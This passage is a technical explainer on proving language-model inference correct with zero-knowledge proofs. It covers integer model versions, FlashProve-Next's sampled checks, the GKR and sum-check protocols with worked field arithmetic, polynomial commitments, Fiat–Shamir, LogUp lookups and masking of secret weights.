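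The extra four bits would add a lot of proving work because they let scores grow to 2³⁰, while the exponential table has only 2²³ entries. A provable version would have to round every score before looking it up, and there is a score for every pair of tokens. Solberg estimates that proving would take 1.30 times as long for 4,096 tokens and 1.68 times as long for 16,384. These estimates are rough, because the proving-time model behind them predicted totals that were too low by a factor of 1.6 to 2.5. On the Qwen3 models, however, dividing the available precision better between queries and keys removed 23% and 53% of the perplexity gap without making the proof any larger.

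### Serving the version that the proof covers

If a provider answers clients with the floating-point model and proves the integer version, the proof concerns a different function. The client might receive "Close the northern depot" together with a valid proof that the integer version recommends closing the southern one. To prove the reply it actually sent, the provider has to generate that reply with the integer version. (The alternative is a looser check, such as FlashProve's policy for whole replies, with the weaker assurance described earlier.)

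Serving the integer version is practical, at least for a model of this size. In Solberg's server, running on one GPU, the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B generated 27.5 tokens per second with one request at a time, compared with 21.0 for the 16-bit model and 25.3 for an 8-bit floating-point version. With 32 requests at once, it reached 79% of the 8-bit version's speed and took 2.7 times as long to process the prompts. Solberg attributes part of this slowdown to less mature kernels.

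Evaluators also have to test the integer version, because that is the model that answers the client. On the evidence above, a score measured on the 16-bit original will usually be a little too high.

### FlashProve-Next

Song objects to integer versions for two reasons. They are expensive to prove, and they are not what providers run. If a floating-point reply differs from the integer version's, an honest provider cannot prove it, and whether a proof succeeds then depends on hidden values inside the model, so failures leak information about them. Song's alternative, FlashProve-Next, keeps the floating-point model and proves that most of its computation was right to within rounding error. (Despite its name, the system has no connection with Anthropic.)

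The server runs its usual software and records the inputs and outputs of each block, which is roughly one matrix product or attention step. The provider then commits to this record. A hash of the commitment determines a random sample of blocks, and the provider proves that each recorded output in the sample is close enough to the exact result for the recorded inputs. Because each check starts from recorded inputs, rounding errors don't build up from one layer to the next.

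A "rounding contract", a published bound on the error of each type of operation, defines what counts as close enough. In the weighted sum above, the two products are 0.555 and −0.992. A contract might allow an error of 1/256 of their combined size, or 1.547/256, which is about 0.006. A recorded result of −0.440 would then pass, and the −0.421 from the quantized version would fail. The bound depends on the size of the products because large products can cancel. If a sum of numbers around 1,000 comes to 0.1, its rounding error is still typical of numbers around 1,000, so a tolerance of 1% of the result would reject an honest computation.

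Song has two thresholds, one for wrong computation (weighted by compute used) and one for tokens that break the sampling rule. Both are 0.5 by default. At that setting, the system draws 105 samples each from prompt processing, reply generation and token choice. Song separates the first two because a 500-token reply to a 10,000-token prompt takes only about 5% of the compute. If the two were sampled together, the whole reply could be wrong without coming near the threshold.

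If half of a pool is wrong, all 105 samples miss the wrong half with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵. The provider can retry, since changing a random value in its commitment produces a new sample. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts, which together succeed with probability at most 2⁻⁴¹. A variant that takes its randomness from an outside source allows fewer retries and needs 153 samples in total instead of 315, but its bound on the error is looser.

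By default, just under half of the computation in each pool may therefore be wrong. A provider can reverse a recommendation with far less wrong computation than that. Suppose it replaces "northern" with "southern" and lets the model continue from there. The rest of the reply will probably argue for closing the southern depot, and each later token follows the sampling rule, so only one token in fifty is wrong. If the 105 draws are independent, the probability that they all miss that token is 0.98¹⁰⁵, or about 12%, so the provider needs about eight attempts on average to avoid detection. Song states that the system doesn't protect against such small changes.

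Part of the remaining guarantee rests on assumptions. Song checked parts of the mathematics by computer but did not prove that real GPU kernels respect their rounding contracts. The evidence that they do comes from measurements on five models, in which none of about 1.85 million blocks of matrix products exceeded its bound. The security proof also needs an unproven assumption about the hash function inside the circuit. The guarantee concerns wrong computation, whereas clients mostly worry about providers that save money. Song can only measure, model by model, how much wrong computation a given saving causes.

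Song's demonstrations are also much smaller than Solberg's. The full proof ran on a model with 0.6 billion parameters. The test on a 4-billion-parameter model used a reduced development setting, and the test on a 30-billion-parameter model covered only part of the claim and used public weights.

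## Proving a layered computation with the GKR protocol

The integer version of a model consists mostly of additions and multiplications of whole numbers, which form an arithmetic circuit with many layers. The GKR protocol, named after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, lets a provider prove to a client that the output of such a circuit is correct, with far less work for the client than running the circuit itself. The client starts with the provider's claim about the output. It then reduces the claim about each layer to one about the layer before it, until only a claim about the inputs remains, which it can check itself.

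The theorem of 2008 concerns circuits with n inputs, S gates (single additions or multiplications) and depth d, which is the number of layers. If the circuit is "log-space uniform", Goldwasser and colleagues prove that:

- The honest prover runs in time poly(S), meaning at most a fixed power of S.
- The verifier runs in time n · poly(d, log S).
- The two exchange d · polylog(S) bits, where polylog(S) is a fixed power of log S.

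For a circuit with a billion gates, the base-2 logarithm of S is about 30, so the verifier's work depends mainly on the number of inputs and the depth. The verifier always accepts a true claim from an honest prover, and the soundness error is at most 1/2 before any repetition.

A circuit is log-space uniform if a program can write out the whole circuit using only about log S bits of memory. That is only enough to store the positions of a few gates, so the circuit has to follow a compact rule, such as "gate j multiplies inputs 2j and 2j + 1". The verifier relies on this rule because reading a list of a billion arbitrary connections would take about as long as evaluating the circuit. If a circuit has no compact rule, the verifier can process the connections before it receives the inputs, but in Goldwasser and colleagues' version it can use the result for only one proof.

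### Layers as polynomials

Checking a few gates directly would be simpler than the GKR protocol, but it fails, as Jin (2024) explains in *Doubly Efficient Proof Systems*. If the verifier asks for the two inputs to the output gate, then for the values that produced those inputs, and so on, the number of values doubles at each layer. If it follows only one randomly chosen input at each layer, the prover can hide a single wrong gate near the circuit's inputs. In a circuit with 20 layers, the verifier would find that gate with a probability of about one in a million.

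The GKR protocol avoids this by turning the values in each layer into a polynomial, so that one wrong value changes the polynomial at almost every point. For example, over the field with 97 elements, the circuit (x₁·x₂) + (x₃·x₄) with inputs 2, 3, 5 and 7 computes the products 6 and 35, then outputs 41.

Number the gates in the middle layer 0 and 1. The multilinear extension of this layer is the polynomial of degree at most one in each variable that gives the right value for each gate number:

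W(b) = 6(1 − b) + 35b = 6 + 29b.

W(0) is 6 and W(1) is 35, but W also has a value at every other element of the field. For example, W(3) is 93, although there is no gate 3. If the prover changed 35 to 36, the polynomial would become 6 + 30b, which differs from W everywhere except at b = 0.

The four inputs need two binary digits each, so their extension has two variables. With 2 at position 00, 3 at 01, 5 at 10 and 7 at 11, it is

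V(p, q) = 2 + 3p + q + pq.

The protocol also needs the connections between layers in polynomial form. A wiring predicate is a function that equals 1 if a given gate takes its inputs from two given gates, and 0 otherwise. The output gate adds gates 0 and 1, so add(b, c) is 1 for b = 0 and c = 1, and 0 for the other three pairs. Its multilinear extension is (1 − b)c. The layer equation then expresses the output as a sum over all pairs of gates in the middle layer:

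output = sum over b, c in {0, 1} of (1 − b) · c · (W(b) + W(c)).

Only the term for b = 0 and c = 1 is nonzero, and it is 6 + 35. This is a roundabout way to write one addition, but it works for layers of any size. In general, a layer has many gates of both types, so the predicates take the gate's own label z as another variable:

Wᵢ(z) = sum over b, c of addᵢ(z, b, c) · (Wᵢ₊₁(b) + Wᵢ₊₁(c)) + multᵢ(z, b, c) · Wᵢ₊₁(b) · Wᵢ₊₁(c).

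The layers are numbered from the output, so layer i + 1 is one step closer to the inputs than layer i. When the predicates are replaced by their multilinear extensions, the equation holds for every z in the field as well as for real gate labels, so the verifier can ask about a random z.

### From the output to the middle layer

The sum-check protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan introduced in the early 1990s, reduces a claim about a sum over many points to a claim about one random point. It fixes one variable per round. For the output gate, it works as follows:

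1. The prover claims that the sum is 41.
2. The prover adds up the terms for c = 0 and c = 1 but leaves b open. It sends the result, (1 − b)(41 + 29b). The verifier checks that the values at b = 0 and b = 1, which are 41 and 0, add up to 41.
3. The verifier picks a random challenge for b, say 3. The polynomial's value there is −2 · 128 = −256, which is 35 in the field.
4. The prover now has to show that the remaining sum, with b fixed at 3, is 35. It sends −2c(99 + 29c). The values at c = 0 and c = 1 are 0 and −256, which add up to 35 in the field.
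5. The verifier picks a challenge for c, say 5. The value is −10 · 244 = −2,440, which is 82 in the field.

The claim is now that (1 − 3) · 5 · (W(3) + W(5)) = 82. The verifier can compute the wiring factor, −10, because it knows the circuit. It doesn't know W, so the prover sends W(3) = 93 and W(5) = 54. Since −10 · (93 + 54) equals 82 in the field, the verifier continues.

But the verifier now has two claims about the middle layer instead of one claim about the output. The number of claims would double at every layer, so the two parties merge them into one. The line 3 + 2t passes through 3 at t = 0 and through 5 at t = 1. The prover sends the polynomial W(3 + 2t), which is 93 + 58t. The verifier checks that it gives 93 at t = 0 and 54 at t = 1, and then picks a random t, say 4. The polynomial's value there is 93 + 232 = 325, or 34 in the field. Since 3 + 2 · 4 = 11, the only remaining claim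 is W(11) = 34.

### From the middle layer to the inputs

Gate z in the middle layer multiplies the inputs at positions z0 and z1. Write the first position as (b₁, b₂) and the second as (c₁, c₂). The extension of the wiring predicate is then

mult = (1 − b₂) · c₂ · [(1 − z)(1 − b₁)(1 − c₁) + z·b₁·c₁].

With z = 11, the claim W(11) = 34 means that the sum of mult · V(b₁, b₂) · V(c₁, c₂) over the 16 ways to set b₁, b₂, c₁ and c₂ to 0 or 1 is 34. The sum-check takes four rounds, one for each variable. In each row below, the message's values at 0 and 1 must add up to the current claim, and its value at the challenge becomes the next claim. All numbers are in the field.

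| Variable | Current claim | Prover's message | Values at 0 and 1 | Challenge | Next claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b₁ | 34 | (2 + 3b₁)(10b₁ − 30) | 37 and 94 | 2 | 17 |
| b₂ | 17 | −10(1 − b₂)(8 + 3b₂) | 17 and 0 | 4 | 18 |
| c₁ | 18 | 37(10 + 12c₁)(3 + 4c₁) | 43 and 72 | 6 | 50 |
| c₂ | 50 | 27c₂(20 + 7c₂) | 0 and 50 | 8 | 23 |

The verifier now needs V(2, 4) and V(6, 8). It knows the four inputs, so it computes these values itself and gets 20 and 76. The wiring factor at the chosen point is 69, and 69 · 20 · 76 = 104,880, which is 23 in the field. This matches the last claim, so the verifier accepts 41 as the output without having computed the two products, 6 and 35.

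### What happens to a false claim

Suppose the prover claims that the output is 42. The honest first message would fail, because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 41. The prover has to send a different polynomial of degree at most 2, and two different polynomials of this degree agree at no more than 2 points. At most 2 of the 97 possible challenges therefore turn the false claim into a true one, which would let the prover escape detection.

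A prover can choose those two points. The polynomial −19 + 14b − 31b² takes values at 0 and 1 that sum to 42, and it agrees with the honest message at b = 3 and b = 10. If the verifier picks either point, the prover can answer honestly from then on, and the verifier accepts the wrong output. As in Freivalds' test, the verifier must not reveal a challenge until it has the prover's message.

Any other challenge leaves the prover with a new false claim. At b = 4, for example, its polynomial gives 26, while the honest one gives 14. The prover can lie again in the next round, but it will again need a challenge at which the false and honest polynomials agree. If it never gets one, a false claim reaches the inputs, and the verifier catches it by calculating the value itself.

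Each of the six sum-check rounds allows at most 2 lucky challenges out of 97. Merging the two claims about W allows one more, because the polynomial on the line has degree 1. Adding up these chances bounds the soundness error of the whole protocol at 13/97, or about 13%.

The error bound falls quickly as the field grows. Consider a circuit with 80 layers of about a million (2²⁰) gates each. A label has 20 binary digits, so each layer takes 40 rounds with messages of degree 2, followed by a merging step with a polynomial of degree 20. That gives 100 lucky challenges per layer, or 8,000 in total. Over a field with about 2⁶¹ elements, the error is about 8,000/2⁶¹, or 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁵, compared with nearly 4 in a million over Solberg's 31-bit field. With the larger field, the prover's messages take up only about 90 kilobytes, although the circuit has 84 million gates.

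### Matrix products in one step

Neural networks suit this protocol well. Their layers repeat the same simple pattern of connections many times, so the verifier can evaluate the wiring predicates quickly. Most of their computation is matrix multiplication, which can be proved with a method that takes much less computation than treating every multiplication as a gate.

Verifying the product of two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices by applying the layer equation to the whole circuit would take about 780 rounds, and the prover would have to process all 2³⁶ intermediate products. Thaler's *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation* (2013) replaced all the layers with a single sum-check of 12 rounds.

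The method uses the definition of a matrix product. Each entry of D = AB is a sum over k of A(i, k) · B(k, j). The same equation holds for the multilinear extensions at any point (r, s) of the field:

D(r, s) = sum over k of A(r, k) · B(k, s).

The matrices from Freivalds' test show how this works. With A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], the product is [[19, 22], [43, 50]], and its extension is 19 + 24i + 3j + 4ij. Suppose the verifier picks the point (2, 3), where the extension equals 100, or 3 in the field with 97 elements. The extensions of A and B are 1 + 2i + k and 5 + 2k + j, so the prover sends the polynomial (5 + k)(8 + 2k). Its values at k = 0 and k = 1 are 40 and 60, which add up to 100. The verifier then picks a challenge for k, say 4, where the polynomial equals 9 · 16, and checks this by computing A(2, 4) = 9 and B(4, 3) = 16 itself. If the prover had sent 51 instead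 of 50 as the last entry of the product, the claimed value at (2, 3) would have been 106, and the prover would have had to send a false polynomial to support it.

The prover does little extra work because, once r and s are fixed, only one row of n numbers from A and one column of n numbers from B remain. Computing these takes about 2n² multiplications, and the sum-check itself takes even fewer. For n = 4,096, this adds about 0.05% to the n³ multiplications of the ordinary method. Thaler measured the times for two smaller sizes:

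| Matrix size | Product, 64-bit integers | Product, field arithmetic | Extra time for the prover | Verifier's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 2.17 s | 9.11 s | 0.03 s | 0.67 s |
| 2,048 × 2,048 | 18.23 s | 73.65 s | 0.13 s | 2.89 s |

Producing the proof takes almost no time compared with computing the matrix product, but switching to field arithmetic made that computation about four times slower. Verification is only 3 times faster than computing the product at the smaller size and 6 times faster at the larger one, because the verifier still has to read the matrices.

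Freivalds' test adds no work for the prover, but the verifier has to see the claimed product. In a chain of products, the prover would therefore have to send every intermediate matrix. Thaler's method reduces a claim about one point of D to a claim about one point of A and one point of B. If B is the result of an earlier product, the next sum-check is applied to the claim about B. Thaler's example is the diameter of a network with a million nodes, which a prover can compute by repeatedly multiplying matrices. The proof takes kilobytes, whereas one of these matrices would take terabytes.

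### Faster provers for the other layers

For everything except matrix products, the prover still has to go through the circuit gate by gate. According to Thaler, a naive GKR prover needs time proportional to at least S³ for a circuit with S gates. Cormode, Mitzenmacher and Thaler reduced this to S log S in 2012, but for a circuit with 2²⁸ gates, the logarithm is still a factor of 28.

Thaler removed the logarithm for circuits with regular connections. The middle layer in the worked example is regular, because gate p always multiplies inputs p0 and p1. The sum can therefore run over gates instead of pairs of inputs:

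W(11) = sum over p of (21p − 10) · V(p, 0) · V(p, 1).

The first factor selects the gate, since it is the extension of "p equals z" at z = 11. The sum has only one variable, so the sum-check takes one round instead of four. The prover sends (21p − 10)(2 + 3p)(3 + 4p), whose values at 0 and 1 are −60 and 385. They add up to 325, which is 34 in the field, as before.

With this form, the prover can also reuse its work from one round to the next by keeping a table of values and halving it after each challenge. The inputs 2, 3, 5 and 7 form a table with four entries. If the challenge for the first variable is 2, the prover combines 2 and 5 into (1 − 2) · 2 + 2 · 5 = 8, and 3 and 7 into (1 − 2) · 3 + 2 · 7 = 11. These are V(2, 0) and V(2, 1), and the prover no longer needs the old entries. Reducing a table of a million entries to one takes fewer than a million of these combinations.

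Thaler tested the provers on an ordinary gate-by-gate circuit for multiplying two 512 × 512 matrices. The earlier prover took 9,759 seconds, and the new one took 38 seconds. Evaluating the circuit without a proof took 6 seconds.

Irregular connections make this harder. For a layer with a million gates that reads from another layer of the same size, the wiring table has 2⁴⁰ entries, one for each pair (b, c), but only about a million of them are nonzero. Halving the table removes mostly zeros, so the prover still has about a million entries to process in most of the rounds. *Libra* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) avoids this by splitting the 40 rounds in half. The first 20 rounds fix only the digits of b, so the prover can sum over c in advance, in one pass over the gates. This leaves a table for b with only a million entries. Once b is fixed, another pass over the gates gives a table of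 the same size for c. Each table halves in every round it is used, so the prover's total time is proportional to the size of the circuit, however its gates are connected.

Xie and colleagues tested Libra on a circuit with 511 evaluations of SHA-256, a common hash function. Libra, which also hides the prover's private data, took 201 seconds to generate the proof, compared with 360 seconds for the fastest of six other systems. Checking Libra's proof took 0.71 seconds. One of the other six systems checked its proofs in 0.002 seconds, but it needed a separate setup for every circuit.

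### The first neural networks

Ghodsi, Gu and Garg (2017) applied these ideas to neural networks in *SafetyNets*, and they say they were the first to do so. The client and server both know the network. The client sends a batch of inputs, and the server returns the results and proves them layer by layer, from last to first. The proof uses Thaler's sum-check for each matrix product and another sum-check for the activations, the nonlinear functions between the products.

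For a speech-recognition network with three hidden layers of 2,000 neurons, the proof added about 5% to the server's running time. For batches of 256 to 2,048 inputs, the client's check was 8 to 82 times faster than running the network, and the proof was under 8 kilobytes. The chance of missing an error was below 2⁻³⁰, or about one in a billion. The 5% is relative to running the same network in field arithmetic. If the server normally used ordinary integers, the overhead would be several times the original running time, judging by Thaler's timings.

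Ghodsi and colleagues restricted their networks so that every step to be proved used only additions and multiplications. The activation function squared its input, replacing the usual functions such as ReLU, which changes negative numbers to 0. Image networks usually keep the largest number in each small region, but these networks added the numbers up. The client computed the final softmax itself. Small networks lost little accuracy from these changes, and the one for handwritten digits still classified 99.4% of the test images correctly.

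Squaring doesn't work well for deep networks because it roughly doubles the number of digits in the values at each layer. In a digit-recognition network with only two convolutional layers, the largest value was 1.3 × 10¹⁵ when Ghodsi and colleagues multiplied inputs and weights by 16 before rounding. With a factor of 64, it was 5.6 × 10²¹, too large for a field with 2⁶¹ − 1 elements. A deep network therefore has to scale its numbers down between layers, which requires rounding.

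In 2021 Liu, Xie and Zhang presented zkCNN, which keeps the weights secret and supports ReLU and max pooling, which takes the largest number in each region. It also has a sum-check designed for convolutions, in which an image network slides a small filter across a picture. The largest network they tested was VGG16, an image classifier with about 15 million parameters, and generating a proof for it took about a minute and a half.

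### What the protocol leaves to the verifier

The verifier's work grows with the depth of the circuit, because every layer needs its own sum-check. A circuit with 80 layers of a million gates requires about 3,280 sequential exchanges. If each takes 50 milliseconds over the internet, the exchanges take nearly three minutes in total, even though the verifier does little computing. Deriving the challenges from a hash function (the Fiat–Shamir transformation) removes the need for these exchanges, but researchers showed in 2025 that this step can fail for some maliciously designed circuits.

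The verifier also needs the value of the input's extension at a random point, and computing it requires reading the whole input, including the weights. A language model uses each weight about once per token, so reading all the weights takes roughly as much work as running the model on a single token. The client still saves work if the proof covers many tokens, because it has to read the weights only once. The clients in Ghodsi and colleagues' tests benefited in the same way from large batches. But the freight company from the first section can't read the weights if they are secret, and it may not have room to store them if they are public. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that if the verifier can get the extension's value from a source it trusts, the rest of its work depends only on the circuit's depth and the logarithm of its size. A polynomial commitment can serve as that source, because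 it lets the prover show a committed polynomial's value at a given point.

Steps such as ReLU and rounding require additional inputs from the prover. To prove that a number is not negative, for example, the prover can supply its binary digits. For 6, these are 1, 1 and 0. The circuit checks that each digit u satisfies u(1 − u) = 0, which is true only for 0 and 1, and that 4 · 1 + 2 · 1 + 0 = 6. In the field with 97 elements, −6 is the same as 91, which a limit of five binary digits excludes. This method adds an input for every digit of every number that the model compares or rounds. Recent systems such as Solberg's use lookup arguments instead.

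Finally, *The GKR Protocol*, a chapter of an online textbook, points out that if a program takes one of two branches depending on its data, the circuit has to compute both. A model such as Llama 4 Maverick uses only a small part of its parameters for each token, but a plain circuit would have to compute with all of them. To avoid this, the prover has to supply the choice of parameters as extra data and prove separately that the model would have made the same choice.

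## Making the proof short, non-interactive and private

At the end of the GKR protocol, the verifier still needs values of the input's extension at random points, such as V(2, 4) = 20 for the inputs 2, 3, 5 and 7 in the worked example. When the inputs include secret weights, the verifier can get these values through a polynomial commitment, a short published value that fixes a polynomial and lets the prover later prove its value at any point.

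### Commitments based on elliptic curves

The best-known polynomial commitment is KZG, which Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg published in 2010. It relies on the fact that f(X) − v is divisible by X − a exactly when f(a) = v. For example, f(X) = 2 + X + X² has the value 14 at X = 3, and

f(X) − 14 = X² + X − 12 = (X − 3)(X + 4).

The quotient X + 4 is evidence that f(3) = 14. For a long polynomial, sending the quotient would take too much space, so KZG checks the equation only at one secret point s. During a setup, someone picks s and publishes its powers s, s², s³ and so on as points on an elliptic curve. Anyone can add these encoded numbers or multiply them by known ones, but nobody can feasibly recover s. The prover can therefore compute an encoding of f(s), which is the commitment, and an encoding of s + 4, which is the proof. The verifier checks that f(s) − 14 = (s − 3)(s + 4) with a pairing,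 an operation that can test one product of two encoded numbers. On a commonly used curve, the commitment and the proof take 48 bytes each, however long the polynomial is. (Versions for polynomials in many variables have somewhat longer proofs.)

Anyone who knows s can prove false values. Suppose s = 5, in the field with 97 elements, and a forger wants to prove the false claim that f(3) = 15. No polynomial quotient exists, but the forger only needs a number q with f(5) − 15 = (5 − 3)q. Since f(5) = 32, this becomes 17 = 2q, and q = 57 works because 114 equals 17 in this field. Whoever runs the setup must therefore delete s. Usually many people contribute to s in turn, and it stays secret if at least one of them deletes their part.

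Proof systems differ in how often they need a setup. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) contrasts Groth16, which needs a new setup for every circuit, with PLONK, whose setup works for any circuit. With Groth16, a provider would have to repeat the setup whenever it changed the model's architecture. Some other elliptic-curve commitments need no secret but have longer proofs. A large quantum computer would break all of these schemes, for example by recovering s from its encoded powers where a scheme uses them.

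### Commitments based on hash functions

Hash-based commitments need no secret setup, and nobody knows a quantum attack that would break them. The prover first expands the data with a Reed–Solomon code. In Solberg's system, Sable, the data become the coefficients of a polynomial, and the prover evaluates it at twice as many points as there are coefficients. The inputs 2, 3, 5 and 7 give 2 + 3X + 5X² + 7X³. In the field with 97 elements, its values at eight suitable points are:

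| Point | 1 | −1 | 22 | −22 | 33 | −33 | 47 | −47 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 17 | 94 | 6 | 85 | 55 | 72 | 70 | 5 |

Changing any of the four inputs changes at least five of the eight values, because two different polynomials of degree at most 3 agree at no more than three points. The prover hashes the values, then hashes the hashes in pairs until only one is left. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the last hash is the commitment. To reveal one value, the prover sends it with the neighbouring hash at each level of the tree, or 24 hashes for a tree with 16 million values.

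To prove a value of the extension, the prover repeatedly folds the data in half. With the challenge 4, the inputs 2 and 3 combine into (1 − 4) · 2 + 4 · 3 = 6, and 5 and 7 combine into 13, so the folded polynomial is 6 + 13X. With the challenge 2, the coefficients 6 and 13 combine into 20, which is V(2, 4).

The verifier can spot-check a fold without seeing the inputs. The values at 1 and −1 are 17 and 94, and 94 is the same as −3. Half their sum is 7 and half their difference is 10, which combine to give (1 − 4) · 7 + 4 · 10 = 19. The prover has also committed to the values of the folded polynomial, so the verifier asks for its value at 1, which should be 19. A prover that folded other data would fail this check at many positions. As with other challenges, the verifier picks the folding numbers at random so that the prover can't know them in advance. A sum-check connects the folded result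 to the point where the verifier needs a value.

Sable checks 153 random positions. By Solberg's analysis, a false value passes one check with probability at most about 0.72, and all 153 with probability about 2⁻⁷³. At each position the prover must reveal part of every column of data, including the model's intermediate values, so a proof takes 106 to 477 MiB for the three models tested. FlashProve's hash-based proofs are smaller, at about 18.78 MB for a 1,024-token request, according to Help Net Security, and the client also downloads a 6.5 MB commitment for the model. Hash-based systems also help the prover because they can use fields whose elements fit in a machine word, while elliptic curves usually require numbers of around 255 bits, which make every multiplication slower.

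### Replacing the verifier's questions with a hash

In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir showed how to remove the back-and-forth between prover and verifier. The prover computes each challenge itself as a hash of everything sent so far, and the verifier later recomputes the same hashes. A Sable proof for 4,096 tokens uses about 510,000 challenges, which would take about seven hours to exchange at 50 milliseconds each. In *OpenLLM*, Yang, Ren and colleagues (2026) also cite the lack of communication as the advantage of their non-interactive proofs over interactive protocols for language models.

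The prover still has to choose each message before it learns the challenge. In the GKR example, the false message −19 + 14b − 31b² escaped detection only if the challenge was 3 or 10. Now the challenge is a hash of data that includes that polynomial, so changing the polynomial also changes the challenge.

But the prover can try false polynomials in private until one gets a hash that lets it pass. In a field with 97 elements, this takes about 49 attempts on average. The error per attempt must therefore be far smaller than in an interactive proof. Solberg puts it at 2⁻¹⁰³·⁴ for Sable, so a prover that computes 2⁶⁴ hashes succeeds with a probability of about one in 700 billion. Part of this security comes from a puzzle that the prover has to solve before the hash determines the 153 positions. Solving it takes about a billion hashes. An honest prover does this once, but a cheating prover has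 to do it again for each attempt.

The hash must cover everything the prover could otherwise change after learning a challenge. Suppose the hash in the GKR example covered the prover's messages but not the inputs. The prover could claim any output, make up messages that pass every check before the last, and compute all the challenges. Only the last check involves the inputs, and it is one equation with four unknowns, so the prover could then choose inputs that satisfy it. For the freight company, the prompt, the reply and the commitment to the weights must therefore all go into the hash before the first challenge.

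Sable first hashes the whole statement, including the decoding policy and a digest of the tables and rounding constants. It then hashes the commitments to all intermediate values before computing the lookup challenges. Next it computes the sum-check challenges, each after the message it tests, and finally the spot-check positions. The values revealed at those positions don't need to be hashed, since no challenge comes after them.

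With this order, soundness rests on the assumption that the hash function behaves like a source of random numbers.

### Lookups as sums of fractions

For softmax, rounding and activation functions, the prover has to show that every value it used is in the model's fixed tables. Sable's lookup argument for this is LogUp, which Ulrich Haböck published in 2022. Let a₁, …, a_N be the values used, and let m(v) be the number of times that v occurs among them. If every value is in the table, then

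1/(Z − a₁) + … + 1/(Z − a_N) = sum over v in the table of m(v)/(Z − v).

Suppose the table contains 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the prover used the values 3, 1, 3 and 0. The identity is then

1/(Z − 3) + 1/(Z − 1) + 1/(Z − 3) + 1/Z = 1/Z + 1/(Z − 1) + 2/(Z − 3).

The verifier tests it at a random Z, say 10. In the field with 97 elements, the fractions on the left are 1/7 = 14, 1/9 = 54, 14 again and 1/10 = 68. They add up to 53, and so do the fractions on the right.

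If the prover used a 4 instead of the second 3, the left side would be 23. No table entry produces the denominator Z − 4, so the two sides are different functions of Z. A prover that knew Z would be 10 could still make the two sides equal by claiming that 0 occurs 35 times and that 1 and 3 occur once each. These false counts work only for Z = 10, so the prover has to commit to its counts before it learns Z.

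Most of Sable's tables contain pairs such as (1, 377), where 1 is the difference between two attention scores and 377 is the corresponding exponential. To look up a pair (x, y), the prover combines it into the single number x + βy, where β is another challenge. If the prover knew that β would be 10, it could replace (1, 377) with the false pair (11, 376), because both give 3,771. So β also has to come after the commitments.

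To prove a long sum of fractions, the prover adds them in pairs, forming a tree of sums. For example, 1/7 + 1/9 becomes 16/63. The prover keeps numerators and denominators separate, so each step needs only additions and multiplications, and the GKR protocol can check the whole tree. Lookups also need much less extra data than the binary digits described earlier. To show that a number lies between 0 and 16,777,215, a circuit based on binary digits needs 24 extra inputs, whereas Sable needs one lookup.

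LogUp is sound only if the number of lookups is smaller than the field's characteristic, which is how many times 1 must be added to itself to give 0. For the field with 97 elements, the characteristic is 97. If a prover looks up the value 4, which is not in the table, 97 times, the left side of the identity gains 97/(Z − 4). This is 0 in the field, so the identity still holds.

Proofs for large models can exceed this limit. A proof for 16,384 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B needs about 7 × 10¹¹ lookups, more than 300 times Sable's characteristic p, which is just under 2³¹. Drawing Z from the larger field with about 2¹²⁴ elements doesn't raise the limit, because that field has the same characteristic. Solberg splits the lookups into chunks of at most 2³⁰, each with its own counts. The 16,384-token proof needs roughly 670 chunks.

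### What repeated proofs reveal

The parts described so far make the proof short and non-interactive, but they don't keep the weights secret. In the GKR example, the prover sent W(3) = 93 and W(5) = 54. Because W has degree 1, the verifier can use these two values to compute the hidden products, W(0) = 6 and W(1) = 35. The spot checks also leak information, because each reveals two of the eight encoded values in the table above, and any four of those values are enough to recover 2, 3, 5 and 7.

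Solberg calculated how fast Sable would reveal a model's weights. A full-size column has 2²³ weights, which the code expands to 2²⁴ values, stored in 2²² groups of four. Each proof reveals 153 random groups, so after T proofs a client has seen an expected fraction 1 − e^(−153T/2²²) of them. Half of the values determine the column, and the fraction reaches one half at

T = 2²² · ln 2 / 153 ≈ 19,000.

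Someone who collected one proof per second would have enough after just over five hours and could then compute every weight with linear algebra.

Masking prevents this by mixing random numbers into the data before encoding. Suppose the prover hides a single weight w in the polynomial w + uX, where u is random. One value of the polynomial at a nonzero point reveals nothing about w, since for every possible w there is exactly one u that fits. A second value reveals both w and u. In general, each random number protects against one more revealed value. The commitment to the weights stays the same from proof to proof, so it needs enough random numbers to cover the values revealed in all the proofs combined.

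This is probably why each FlashProve commitment can be used only a limited number of times. Solberg gives the limit as 688,127 batches, or about 16.5 million requests at 24 per batch. Committing to the weights again takes about 39 minutes, according to Help Net Security. At FlashProve's reported speed of 110 tokens per second, one GPU handling 1,024-token requests would take almost five years to reach the limit. A fleet of 10,000 GPUs sharing one commitment would reach it in a little over four hours.

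Song proposes a commitment without such a limit. The provider hides the opened values from the client and uses another zero-knowledge proof to show that it opened them correctly, so the client learns nothing from them however many proofs it collects.

Sum-check messages need masks too. In the matrix example of the previous section, the prover sent (5 + k)(8 + 2k) = 40 + 18k + 2k², whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 3 in the field with 97 elements. To hide this polynomial, the prover first commits to a random one, such as 13 + 60k + 71k², and announces that its values at 0 and 1 add up to 60. The verifier picks a random multiplier, say 2, and the prover sends the original polynomial plus twice the mask, which is 66 + 41k + 47k². The verifier checks that the values at 0 and 1 add up to 3 + 2 · 60, or 26 in the field. At the end, the prover proves the mask's value at the final challenge, so that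 the verifier can subtract twice that value. The values of the two matrices' extensions need separate masks.

Masking can add little to the prover's work. Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes VEIL, which adds zero knowledge to hash-based proof systems for about 3% more work by the prover. This figure comes from Succinct, which developed VEIL, and the roughly 30-page security argument had not been peer reviewed. When the team used Claude to translate the main theorems into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, they found that one protocol hid its data only up to a tiny statistical difference, not perfectly as they had claimed. Dalal says the difference doesn't matter in practice.

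Sable's protection against wrap-around assumes that every weight lies between −127 and 127. Anyone can check this for a public model, but a provider with secret weights could commit to larger numbers. Solberg suggests a one-time proof that all weights are in range but has not built it. The proof would need about 33 billion lookups for a 32-billion-parameter model.

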